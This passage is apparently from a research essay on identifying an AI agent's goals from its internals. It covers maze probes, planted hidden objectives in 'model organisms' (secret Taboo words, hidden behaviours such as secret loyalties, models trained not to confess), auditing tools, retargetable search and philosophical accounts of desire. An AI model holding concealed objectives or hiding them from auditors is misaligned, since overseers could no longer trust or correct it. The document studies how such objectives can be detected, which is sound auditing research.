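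If the decoded map represents the model's beliefs, some of the model's mistakes may be sensible moves based on a false map. Arghal and colleagues report that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from poor information rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Using the decoded map is a reasonable way to separate errors that behaviour alone can't distinguish. But they assume, as in their behavioural tests, that the model's goal is to reach the goal square. Some of the wrong moves may also be right in the decoded maze by chance, because in an open maze two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal.

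The model also might not use the information that the probe found. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a maze and on a version of it with the agent or the goal moved, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer at the positions in the text where the probe had read the map had no effect on the model's actions. Copying changed the actions only when they replaced all the layers at once, and only at the words that describe the maze or at the last word before the action. Replacing every layer at the description of the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so the result is little evidence of where the model keeps its goal.

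They also conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, because a linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy in mazes where the non-linear one reached 75.7%. The linear probe's setup doesn't support this conclusion. The probe adds a term computed from the activations to a term computed from a square's coordinates, so the activations can only change the odds of holding the goal by the same amount for every square. The probe would therefore do badly at locating the goal even if the model encoded the goal's position linearly.

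### Reading a task from raw weights

One experiment seems to show that goals can't be read from a network's internals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

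Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. The result supports part of their wider argument that goals are not objective properties of a system. They acknowledge that the result may instead reflect a limitation of the classifier they used to read the weights.

That seems likely, because the weights normally do contain the answer. Running one of the trained networks on points from both tasks would show which ones it sorted correctly. The second classifier had to work this out from the weights alone, without running the network. Weights are also hard to compare across networks, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that do the same thing may therefore have quite different weights in the same position.

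The result is even weaker as evidence about agents. A network that sorts points produces one answer and stops. It doesn't pursue a target as its situation changes, so calling its training task a goal is a stretch. Mini and colleagues also studied activations, which vary from maze to maze, rather than raw weights, and compared them with the position of the cheese, which they could see. The weight-reading classifier's failure is more relevant to the network's attraction to the corner, which may exist only in the weights, but it still shows only that one method failed on one pair of tasks.

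### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody has an independent record of the maze network's goal, so nobody can check the label. One way around this is to train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether someone else can recover it. A model made for such a purpose is called a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of other species.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried this with 20 language models trained to play Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never writes the word. Because the word does not appear in the conversation, an investigator has to recover it from what the model learned in training.

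Their tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt. The researchers record activations from the suspect model, add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions, and ask a question in English. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered the instructions an assistant had received, whether a text had some property, and which words came before or after a passage. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

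The oracle named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed instructions hidden in a code, and the oracle recovered those instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text.

We can give these percentages because the trainers knew which word they had planted. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which uses the same Taboo task, notes that the auditor's question "has an exact answer". There is no such answer for the maze channels. The maze network's trainers knew they had rewarded reaching the cheese, but the network often goes to the corner.

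So knowing how a model was trained is not enough to know what goal it learned. Researchers who plant an objective have to check that the model learned it, and they do this mainly by observing its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists earlier studies that report how often the model shows the planted behaviour but measure little else. If a Taboo model gives good hints and never writes the word, the trainers can reasonably say that it is keeping a secret, but they have chosen that description, and other decompositions fit the same behaviour. The oracle's answer is counted as right when it matches the trainers' description.

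The oracle's vocabulary also comes from people. In training, it learned to describe activations in English by matching answers to questions about instructions, tone and truth. If it reports that a model's "goal" is to make the user guess a word, it is using the word "goal" much as an English speaker would. This may be what we want, but it means the oracle's answers depend on human assumptions about what counts as a goal, as Armstrong expects of any successful method.

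Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a similar tool to turn a model's activations into a list of its instructions, prohibitions and subgoals, including hidden objectives. A model may represent an attacker's instruction without trying to follow it, so the list could include instructions that are not the model's goals.

### Changing what a model expects to earn a reward

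A second study concerns a model whose objective is more like a motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated investigators a tool that describes activations in English. These investigators found the root cause of the behaviour more often than investigators with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that produced it.

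The tool consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Training therefore does not need people to supply correct answers, but the objective does not require the texts to be true.

Because the second model turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test how the edit affects behavior. In one toy task, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations said that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude's answers changed accordingly. The researchers describe this as changing the model's perception of what will earn a reward.

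Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the experiment connects the state to the model's choice but doesn't show what kind of state it is. It could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the task's instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. All three would respond to the edit in the same direction. The same question of goal or belief arose with the maze channels, in a much smaller network.

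Here, too, researchers could narrow the possibilities by making the same edit and then asking the model to predict which numbers another player will choose to earn the reward. The prediction should change if the edited state is a belief about the reward. But it might also change if the state is only a disposition to give certain numbers as answers, so the question should ask for a description such as "odd" or "even" instead of a number.

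Another edit involved a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The tool's description mentioned a rabbit. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to a mouse, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme about half the time, and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. They call the original state a plan. But a language model writes by predicting what comes next, so a forecast that the line will end in "rabbit" would have the same effect as an intention to end it that way.

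### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

How well interpretability tools recover a planted objective depends on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts by talking to the model. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of texts and did not examine the model's internals.

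Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models on invented documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Among models with the simpler kind of training against confession, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but hardly changed it for those trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has learned facts about itself as well as habits. The tools may therefore be recovering those facts instead of what drives the behaviour.

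*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the training method more carefully, using 61 small models made with seven methods. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools still detected the behaviour far more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method mixed the behaviour into the model's ordinary training data instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to detect. Success with a planted objective is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would find one that arose by accident, as the maze network's attraction to the corner did.

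The planted behaviours included false facts about baking cakes, which the researchers class as a belief, and a taste for Italian food, which they class as a preference. Two of their four tests measure how much probability a tool assigns to words related to the planted topic. A word such as "pasta" would raise the score whether the model prefers Italian food or expects the user to ask for it.

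## Defining the goal as the part that can be retargeted

Editing the maze network and the language models changed what they did, but the edited states could have been beliefs as easily as goals. A researcher could try to avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what a component must do to count as a goal. A natural requirement is that when someone writes a new target into the component, the rest of the system pursues that target as skilfully as the old one.

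The requirement comes from "Just Retarget the Search", a proposal for making AI systems safe. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argues that people with good enough interpretability tools could find the part of an AI that searches for plans and point it at a target of their choice, so they would not need complicated training schemes.

### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) explains as the claim that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts for thinking about the world. If so, an AI may form a concept of what its user intends that resembles ours. The second is that training produces an internal *general-purpose search*, a process that accepts any goal from a broad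 range and returns a plan for achieving it. Wentworth relies here on Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can produce optimizers. It is not clear how anyone would recognise such a search. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that researchers can name clear examples of search but have little idea what kind of algorithm to expect inside a neural network.

Given both assumptions, the proposal has three steps:

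1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

Wentworth thinks the first step will probably be more like writing the target in the AI's internal language than choosing from a list of concepts. He also expects that engineers would have to repeat the retargeting during training, so that the system does not become dangerous before they retarget it.

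He claims that this would completely solve *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers chose. He concedes that it would not solve *outer alignment*, which is choosing a good objective. He therefore would not trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The proposal avoids part of the no-free-lunch problem, because engineers can overwrite a target without knowing what the old one was. But the problem returns in the first step if the new target is what some person wants. The AI would presumably have learned its concept of that person's wants largely from human behaviour, which is compatible with every reward function. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help if minds that study people tend to decompose behaviour in the reasonable way, but that is an empirical claim and needs its own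 evidence. Even if it is true, engineers have to know which encoding inside the agent corresponds to the goal they have in mind, as *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) notes, so they need a label for the concept before they can use it as a target.

### A criterion for being the goal

Wentworth's proposal suggests a definition of "goal", though he isn't trying to give one. A component is an agent's goal if, for every target in a broad range, someone can make the agent pursue that target competently in many situations by changing only the value in that component. *Retargetability* is the property of having such a component. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes Wentworth's idea as finding "utility-function-like components" and replacing calls to them with calls to the user's values. The definition above is one way to make "utility-function-like"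 precise.

It excludes the indifferent planner immediately, since writing a new reward function into that planner changes nothing.

The greedy planner is harder to exclude because overwriting the chess network's scores changes its moves. That is enough to meet a weak version of the criterion, which requires only that rewriting the component redirects behaviour.

A smaller example shows what a stronger version would require. Two robots navigate a floor of 100 squares, moving one square at a time in any of four directions. The planning robot stores the number of its target square and works out a route to it. For each square, the scoring robot stores a score for each of the four moves, and it makes the move with the highest score. Suppose both robots have the same policy, which takes them to square 37.

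An engineer can send the planning robot to square 80 by changing one stored number. There are 100 squares to choose from, so she supplies less than 7 bits of information. To send the scoring robot there, she has to decide which of the four moves should score highest on each of the other 99 squares. That takes 2 bits per square, or 198 bits, and she can't supply them unless she already knows the way from every square. If someone later closes a door, the planning robot finds another route, but the engineer has to rewrite the scoring robot's numbers.

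The scoring robot does go to square 80, but the skill that gets it there is the engineer's. The strong version of the criterion therefore requires that a brief specification of the target be enough to produce skilled behaviour. The planning robot's stored number meets this requirement, but the scoring robot's scores do not. The anti-greedy planner fails for the same reason, since it differs only in treating the scores as dislikes.

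The strong version is progress because it excludes the greedy reading, which interventions alone could not do. It does so using how much the experimenter has to put in as a criterion.

A third robot could pass without any planning by storing 100 complete sets of scores, one for each target square, and using a dial to select among them. Setting the dial takes less than 7 bits, and the robot then goes skilfully to the chosen square as long as no one closes a door. So whether it passes depends on how many targets and situations we require, and we can't determine either number from the robot itself.

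### Whether competence is another assumption

We can objectively measure how well a robot's movements serve a given target, for example by comparing the number of steps it takes to reach square 80 with the shortest route. But however many times we rewrite the stored square, we can't rule out the reversed interpretation, that the planning robot wants to avoid that square and always fails.

The criterion rejects that reading because the robot would be pursuing its goal incompetently. This is sensible, but it assumes something about the agent's rationality, so the competence requirement is a bridging assumption if we use it to infer what an agent wants.

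A defender could reply that the criterion is a definition and so needs no evidence, because "goal" just means whatever target the system can be redirected from. But this leaves open whether a goal in this sense is something the agent wants. Suppose someone could rewrite the craving of the smoker who might want never to smoke, so that she craved chewing gum instead. She would find a shop and buy gum as efficiently as she used to buy cigarettes. Her original craving therefore counts as a goal, but a friend deciding whether to hide her cigarettes would learn nothing from this about whether she wanted to have that craving.

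Beliefs can pass the test too. A thermostat turns on the heating when its thermometer reading falls below its setting. Someone who wants the room three degrees warmer can raise the setting by three degrees or make the thermometer read three degrees too low. Either way she changes one number, and the thermostat keeps the room at the new temperature as steadily as before. We would call the setting the goal and the reading a belief because the reading normally follows the temperature of the room. The criterion doesn't capture this difference, because it depends only on what happens after someone rewrites a component, not on what usually causes the component's state.

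Requiring a broader range of targets helps distinguish goals from beliefs in more complicated agents. A false belief about where the hammer is can send a household robot to any room, but it can't make the robot water the plants. In a maze, every target is a place, so this difference doesn't arise.

### Heuristics made for one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, another researcher, Rohin Shah, doubted that the AI systems we care about will contain a search that anyone can retarget. He considered the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works and saw only weak arguments for it. He also pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in how it came up with those plans.

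If a robot always generates ten routes to the kitchen, and an engineer changes the final comparison to favour the garage, the robot will choose whichever kitchen route passes closest to the garage. The engineer has changed what the robot selects for, but its route-finding skill is still directed at the kitchen.

Wentworth replied that search need not mean listing plans and checking each one. His example was A*, a standard method for finding routes. It keeps a list of places it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated steps remaining. The estimate is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that directs the search.

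Shah also had A* in mind, and thought it supported his side, because an engineer would have to change the heuristic along with the target. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long, straight corridor, with the kitchen 10 squares to the west and the garage 10 squares to the east. An engineer changes the target from the kitchen to the garage but leaves the old heuristic, which estimates the distance to the kitchen. Every square between the robot and the kitchen then has a total of 10. Each step east adds 2, so the garage has a total of 30, as does the square 10 steps beyond the kitchen. A* therefore explores about 20 squares in the wrong direction before it reaches the garage. With a heuristic for the garage, it would explore only the 10 squares on the way there.

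Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics automatically by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route between two points is a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate of the distance through the real maze. A program can calculate this estimate for any target. He added that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so an agent could keep them when its target changed.

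This shows that an agent with skilled, retargetable search is possible, but not that training would produce one. Shah asked why a system that only ever had one goal would not learn heuristics specific to that goal if they made it more efficient.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines retargetable search with specialised heuristics that help only with winning. The commenter imagined retargeting it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. (Each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain any, so a better example would be keeping as many pawns as possible until the end of the game.) The program's rules for recognising a promising position would no longer help, and neither would its tables of solved endgames. The commenter thought the loss could be enormous, like replacing an efficient sorting method with shuffling the list until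 it happens to be in order.

One reply accepted this for specialised programs but said that they are not the general systems that pose most of the danger. That may be a good answer for Wentworth's purposes, but it leaves the criterion's problem with specialised programs unsolved. If any program has a goal, a chess program that searches for ways to win seems to have one. Yet if someone rewrote the part that defines a win, the program might pursue the new target badly, and the strong version would then imply that winning had never been its goal. We could allow some loss of skill, but we would have to decide how much.

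### Subgoals and the outermost call

A robot fetching a hammer from the garage may first have to find the key to the garage door. If its search is general-purpose, it can use the same process to find both. Wentworth expects such a search to develop partly because a system that breaks problems into smaller problems can use it to solve all of them.

Subgoals are as retargetable as final goals. If an engineer replaces "key" with "ladder" in the search for the key, the robot will look for a ladder just as competently. The criterion would therefore count the key as the robot's goal, even though the robot was only looking for the key to get the hammer.

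Wentworth said that engineers should retarget only the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. In the robot, this is the search for the hammer. An experimenter can tell this search from a subgoal by changing each one. If she makes the robot search for a ladder instead of the key, it finds one, still can't open the door, and goes back to looking for the key. When she changes the search for the hammer, the robot gives up on the key as well. A change to the outermost call lasts and brings new subgoals with it, whereas the rest of the system tends to correct a change to a subgoal.

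But an outermost search may not be the outermost part of the agent. Shah distinguished between a system that consists entirely of one search with a fixed goal and a system that uses search as a tool, with some other part choosing what to search for. When Wentworth said he was thinking of roughly the second design, Shah asked what its objective would be. In the robot, some other part turned a person's request into the target "hammer". An engineer could also redirect the robot's competent behaviour by changing that part to obey a different person. We could say the robot's goal is to fetch the hammer or to do what its owner asks, depending on whether we count the part that handles requests as part of the goal or part of the machinery around it.

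Shah eventually agreed that a trained system could plausibly have the design Wentworth described, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on and to rely less on search.

### Retargeting a person

Shah also asked whether we could retarget an adult human if we could read and edit the person's brain. He expected we could not. Wentworth thought we basically could, though the result would be quite different from a normal person.

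Wentworth's evidence was that people already take on almost any task. Over two years, one of his acquaintances had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He concluded that humans have a retargetable search and redirect it all the time. But he thought most people hardly use it and act mostly on habits and ready-made answers. Someone whose search was permanently fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike ordinary people.

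If Wentworth is right, the criterion picks out the wrong thing in humans. The part we can easily redirect holds a person's current task, and someone who spends December shipping books need not care about books. She might care about her friends, her salary or being thought reliable, and these may affect her mainly through habits and feelings that involve no search. The criterion would then miss most of what an observer hoped to learn about humans, the agents Armstrong and Mindermann were most concerned with.

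### An agent in an open-ended game

*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to retarget a small trained agent, which its author describes more fully in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025). The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, over a billion steps. Players survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, earning rewards for a long series of achievements. Many achievements depend on others; a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author hoped these dependencies would encourage the agent to develop long-range reasoning that could serve many goals.

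The author first tried to find a current goal in the agent's activations by training linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because the next step is often obvious from the game. Adding the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

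The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison of probes is weak evidence for this, because if the situation reveals the next target, a probe on the observations will do well whether or not the agent stores that target. The failed attempt to redirect the agent is better evidence, but it used only one method.

In the second attempt, the author changed the weights. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on 12 rewards, while discouraging large changes to the weights. Four rewards were for killing a particular kind of creature, such as cows or zombies. Four were for gathering a material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. For each copy, the author then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

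Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the copy did. Training on the same reward with different random worlds changed many of the same weights. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. An agent that received the weights for two rewards at once mostly pursued both.

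This result partly meets the weak criterion. Small changes were enough to redirect the agent, which suggests that it already had most of the skill it needed. But nobody could have written those changes down from a description of the target. Finding them required training a copy of the agent for 50 million steps, and that training could have supplied some of the skill. The agent also seems to have separate weights for separate goals, rather than one place where any target could be inserted. In this respect it is more like the robot with a set of scores for each square than the robot that plans.

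The author thinks the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range reasoning. Training it to gather coal, for instance, may only strengthen habits that were already useful for gathering coal. The author calls the evidence about the weights inconclusive. The author also suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, since they may have learned about almost any goal we would want to give them.

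### Networks that plan in Sokoban

The Craftax agent may have been a poor test because it did not plan. Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes abandoned a route that would not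 work.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the activations at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the network then solved by the long route, averaged over five sets of probes, with random vectors for comparison.

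| Layer edited | Player's route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits redirect the network very effectively, but only to another way of solving the same puzzle. In Wentworth's terms, they change a subgoal. Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so these results do not show whether the network would have returned to the short route if they had stopped.

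Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design in more detail. They found channels that directly represent the planned moves, and weights that extend a plan one square at a time. They also improved the network's planning without changing its target. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they were complete. When they multiplied the weights that maintain its plans by 1.2, it solved a 40 × 40 version of a puzzle that it had previously failed to solve.

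They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that arises through training, with a learned value function. If the network has a retargetable goal, it is most likely in a group of eight channels that mainly mark the target squares. An experimenter could mark an ordinary square in these channels and see whether the network pushed a box there. This would test redirection, which the edits to its route do not. But the network might push the box there because it mistook the square for a target. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban, presumably because every puzzle sets the same task.

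Arghal and colleagues trained decoders to read a language model's next ten moves in a maze from its activations, before and after it reasoned in writing. A decoder can reveal a plan, but someone would still have to rewrite the target to see whether the model would make a new plan to reach it.

Another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues raises the original problem again. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. The researchers gave it a puzzle with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and started it with all but the last two squares of each plan already drawn. It took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer plan and two from the shorter one, it took the shorter route. They conclude that the network really values a plan that is close to completion here, and that it normally takes short routes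 only because short plans are complete sooner.

We could also say that the network has short routes as part of its goal and estimates their length by how soon a plan is complete. That estimate works well in ordinary play but goes wrong when someone draws most of the plan in advance. Taking the route of 13 squares was then a mistake, whereas on Taufeeque and colleagues' reading it achieved the network's goal. The retargetability criterion favours leaving length out of the goal, because the preference for short routes comes from how the network builds its plans, not from a component that anyone could set to a different value. But the weights and activations are the same on both readings.

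## Defining the goal by its functional role

Changing a component and observing the effects can't distinguish a thermostat's setting from its thermometer reading, because the two differ in what normally causes them. *Functionalism*, a view in the philosophy of mind, defines a mental state by its *functional role*, which consists of both what typically causes the state and what it causes in combination with other states. On this view, a goal is a state that combines with the agent's beliefs to produce actions that would achieve something if those beliefs were true. A researcher who finds a state with this role can call it a goal, because for a functionalist, having the role is all it takes to be one.

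### What separates a goal from a belief

A *propositional attitude* is a state such as a belief or desire, directed at something that can be true or false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason for researchers to look for attitudes instead of topics. If they find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, they don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If they find that it represents a war, they still need to know whether it believes that a war has started, is trying to start one, or is only supposing that one has started to think through the consequences.

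Philosophers usually explain the difference between beliefs and goals by their *direction of fit*. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man should correct the mistake by changing what is in the basket, and the detective should correct his by changing the list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, whereas a goal is like the shopper's because the world should match it.

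The word "should" makes this a standard, which a researcher can't observe. Michael Smith, another philosopher, proposed a version based on what the states tend to do. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the agent sees that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes the agent to make it rain if it can. The thermostat passes this test. If someone opens a window, the reading falls with the room's temperature, but the setting stays the same and the heating comes on.

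Some states have both directions of fit. Ruth Millikan named them "pushmi-pullyu representations". The channels that track the cheese's position in the maze network may be an example, since they change when the cheese moves and also steer the network towards it.

According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, another mark of a goal is that it combines with new information. Psychologists use this property to test whether animals have goals. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and then the experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal further training, the experimenters take this as evidence that the rat represents a goal and does not just have a habit.

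Goals can also be combined in a way that actions cannot. The same paper describes a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and in a separate situation wants the big cheese and a small pink one. If the small cheeses lie on opposite sides of the direct path to the big one, averaging the rat's two routes would send it straight up the middle, and it would miss both small cheeses. Combining the two goals before working out the best route would lead the rat to all three. This is another reason not to describe a network's scores for its moves as its goal. Averaging the scores for two tasks may produce behaviour that serves neither well, whereas an agent that stored its targets could plan for both.

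The paper does not offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for being a goal. It also says that goals relate to behaviour "via a principle of rationality". So the definition assumes something about rationality, and an observer who uses it to label a component makes the same assumption.

### Concepts with more requirements

Armstrong addresses ambiguous labels by adding requirements of this kind. He compares the result to what philosophers call a *thick* concept, one with a lot of descriptive content, such as "cruel". He wants a concept of preference so rich that only clear preferences fit it.

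One of his requirements is that observations should change preferences less, or at least much more slowly, than they change beliefs. If, in the robot that multiplies two numbers for each door, the numbers from module X change with every new scene while those from module Y change only after a meal, then Y is the better candidate for preferences. We could not learn this from the wiring diagram. But the requirement has exceptions, since a person's thirst may come and go within an hour while her knowledge of where the kitchen is lasts for years.

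For humans, Armstrong would add much more specific requirements, such as that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany large personal crises, and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. He says that people have to supply these judgements explicitly, because observation alone reveals only the unlabelled mechanism. But he doesn't sharply separate a mechanism's structure from its meaning, and he expects the number of plausible meanings to fall quickly as the requirements accumulate.

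The speed requirement doesn't help with the sign reversal, because a number changes at the same speed whether we read it as a reward or as a cost. The requirement about anger does help, because a man who goes red and shouts every time he gets a certain result probably didn't want it. But this works only because we have already decided that shouting expresses anger and not delight.

### Starting from all the physical facts

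In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked what we would have to add to physics to arrive at a person's beliefs and desires. He imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the position of every particle, his whole history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances, but do not yet know what he believes, what he wants, or what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine these things, not how anyone could find them out in practice.

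Lewis assumed that Karl's physical mechanism, together with his history and surroundings, determines his beliefs and desires. But he also thought that inferring them from the physical facts requires constraints, which he took from our common-sense theory of persons. This theory defines its own terms, so something counts as a system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory. The theory also includes the empirical claim, which Lewis considered extremely well confirmed, that nearly every human being has such a system.

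He listed six principles. Four involve Karl's language, such as the principle that what Karl can be brought to say normally expresses what he believes. The other two matter most here.

- *Rationalization* says that Karl's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for what he does. In the terms of decision theory, his action should have the highest *expected utility* of those available, meaning the value of each possible outcome to him, weighted by how likely he thinks it is.
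- *Charity* says that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis admitted that this means what he ought to in our opinion, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" In a more careful version, Karl shares our general way of learning from evidence and our basic values, but his evidence may have led him to different conclusions.

### How the principles exclude the reversed reading

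We can apply the two principles to Alice's Program I, which evaluates her full house from the cards alone. Like Program II, it has four readings, which differ only in where the signs are reversed.

| What Alice expects | What she wants | How she chooses | Rationalization | Charity about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | To win | Best option | Fits | Fits |
| To lose | To lose | Best option | Fits | Conflicts |
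| To win | To lose | Worst option | Conflicts | Fits |
| To lose | To win | Worst option | Conflicts | Conflicts |

Only the top row fits both principles. Rationalization excludes every reading in which Alice picks the worst option. Charity excludes every reading in which she looks at an almost unbeatable hand and expects to lose, because nobody who learned from evidence as we do would expect that. We reached this result without assuming anything about what a person ought to want.

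Program II is harder because it estimates Bob's hand from his manner, and his confidence could reasonably suggest either a strong hand or a bluff. Charity has to use Alice's history. If Bob has usually been confident when he had good cards, Alice should take his confidence as a bad sign.

Among the degenerate decompositions, Rationalization excludes the anti-greedy planner but fits the greedy planner perfectly, since an agent that wants only to do whatever it does always takes its best option. Strictly, it also allows the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. If Karl wants nothing, all his actions tie for the highest expected utility, although it would be odd to say he has good reasons for any of them. To exclude the greedy and indifferent planners, we need the part of Charity that concerns desires.

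Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* collects Lewis's later views on this from about two decades of articles and letters. In the mature theory, *principles of fit* connect states to their causes and effects, and *principles of humanity* limit what a person can intelligibly believe or want. For example, nobody has a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. The greedy planner's reward function would be a far longer list of equally arbitrary wants. Lewis thought that fit alone would leave the content of people's attitudes severely underdetermined, so he needed the principles of humanity too.

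Lewis's simplified model of fit gives precise roles to beliefs and values. Suppose a state consists of probabilities P and basic values U, and evidence e puts the agent into a new state. The new state should consist of P(· | e), the probabilities conditional on e, and the same U. Each state should cause actions that maximise expected utility according to its own probabilities and values. So evidence changes beliefs but not basic values, which is the most extreme form of Armstrong's speed requirement. Lewis considered it a serious oversimplification to ignore changes in basic values.

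The model also depends on what the agent would do with evidence it never receives. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns because he would run from a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. Interventions on a network can provide some evidence of how the agent would respond, because a researcher can give the network any input she likes and see what state it enters.

### What even perfect rationality leaves open

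In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Rationalization leaves too much undetermined even for an agent who satisfies it perfectly. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent's preferences determine the product of a proposition's probability and its utility, but not the two separately.

They ask us to compare two propositions about a woman called Karla. The first is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. The second is the same, except that it will snow in Copenhagen. She surely finds one more likely than the other. The two accounts of her attitudes below use invented numbers and set the utility of learning nothing new at zero.

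| Proposition | Account A: probability × utility | Account B: probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| Snow in London, and a successful career | 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 | 0.27 × 1.33 = 0.36 |
| Snow in Copenhagen, and a successful career | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 |

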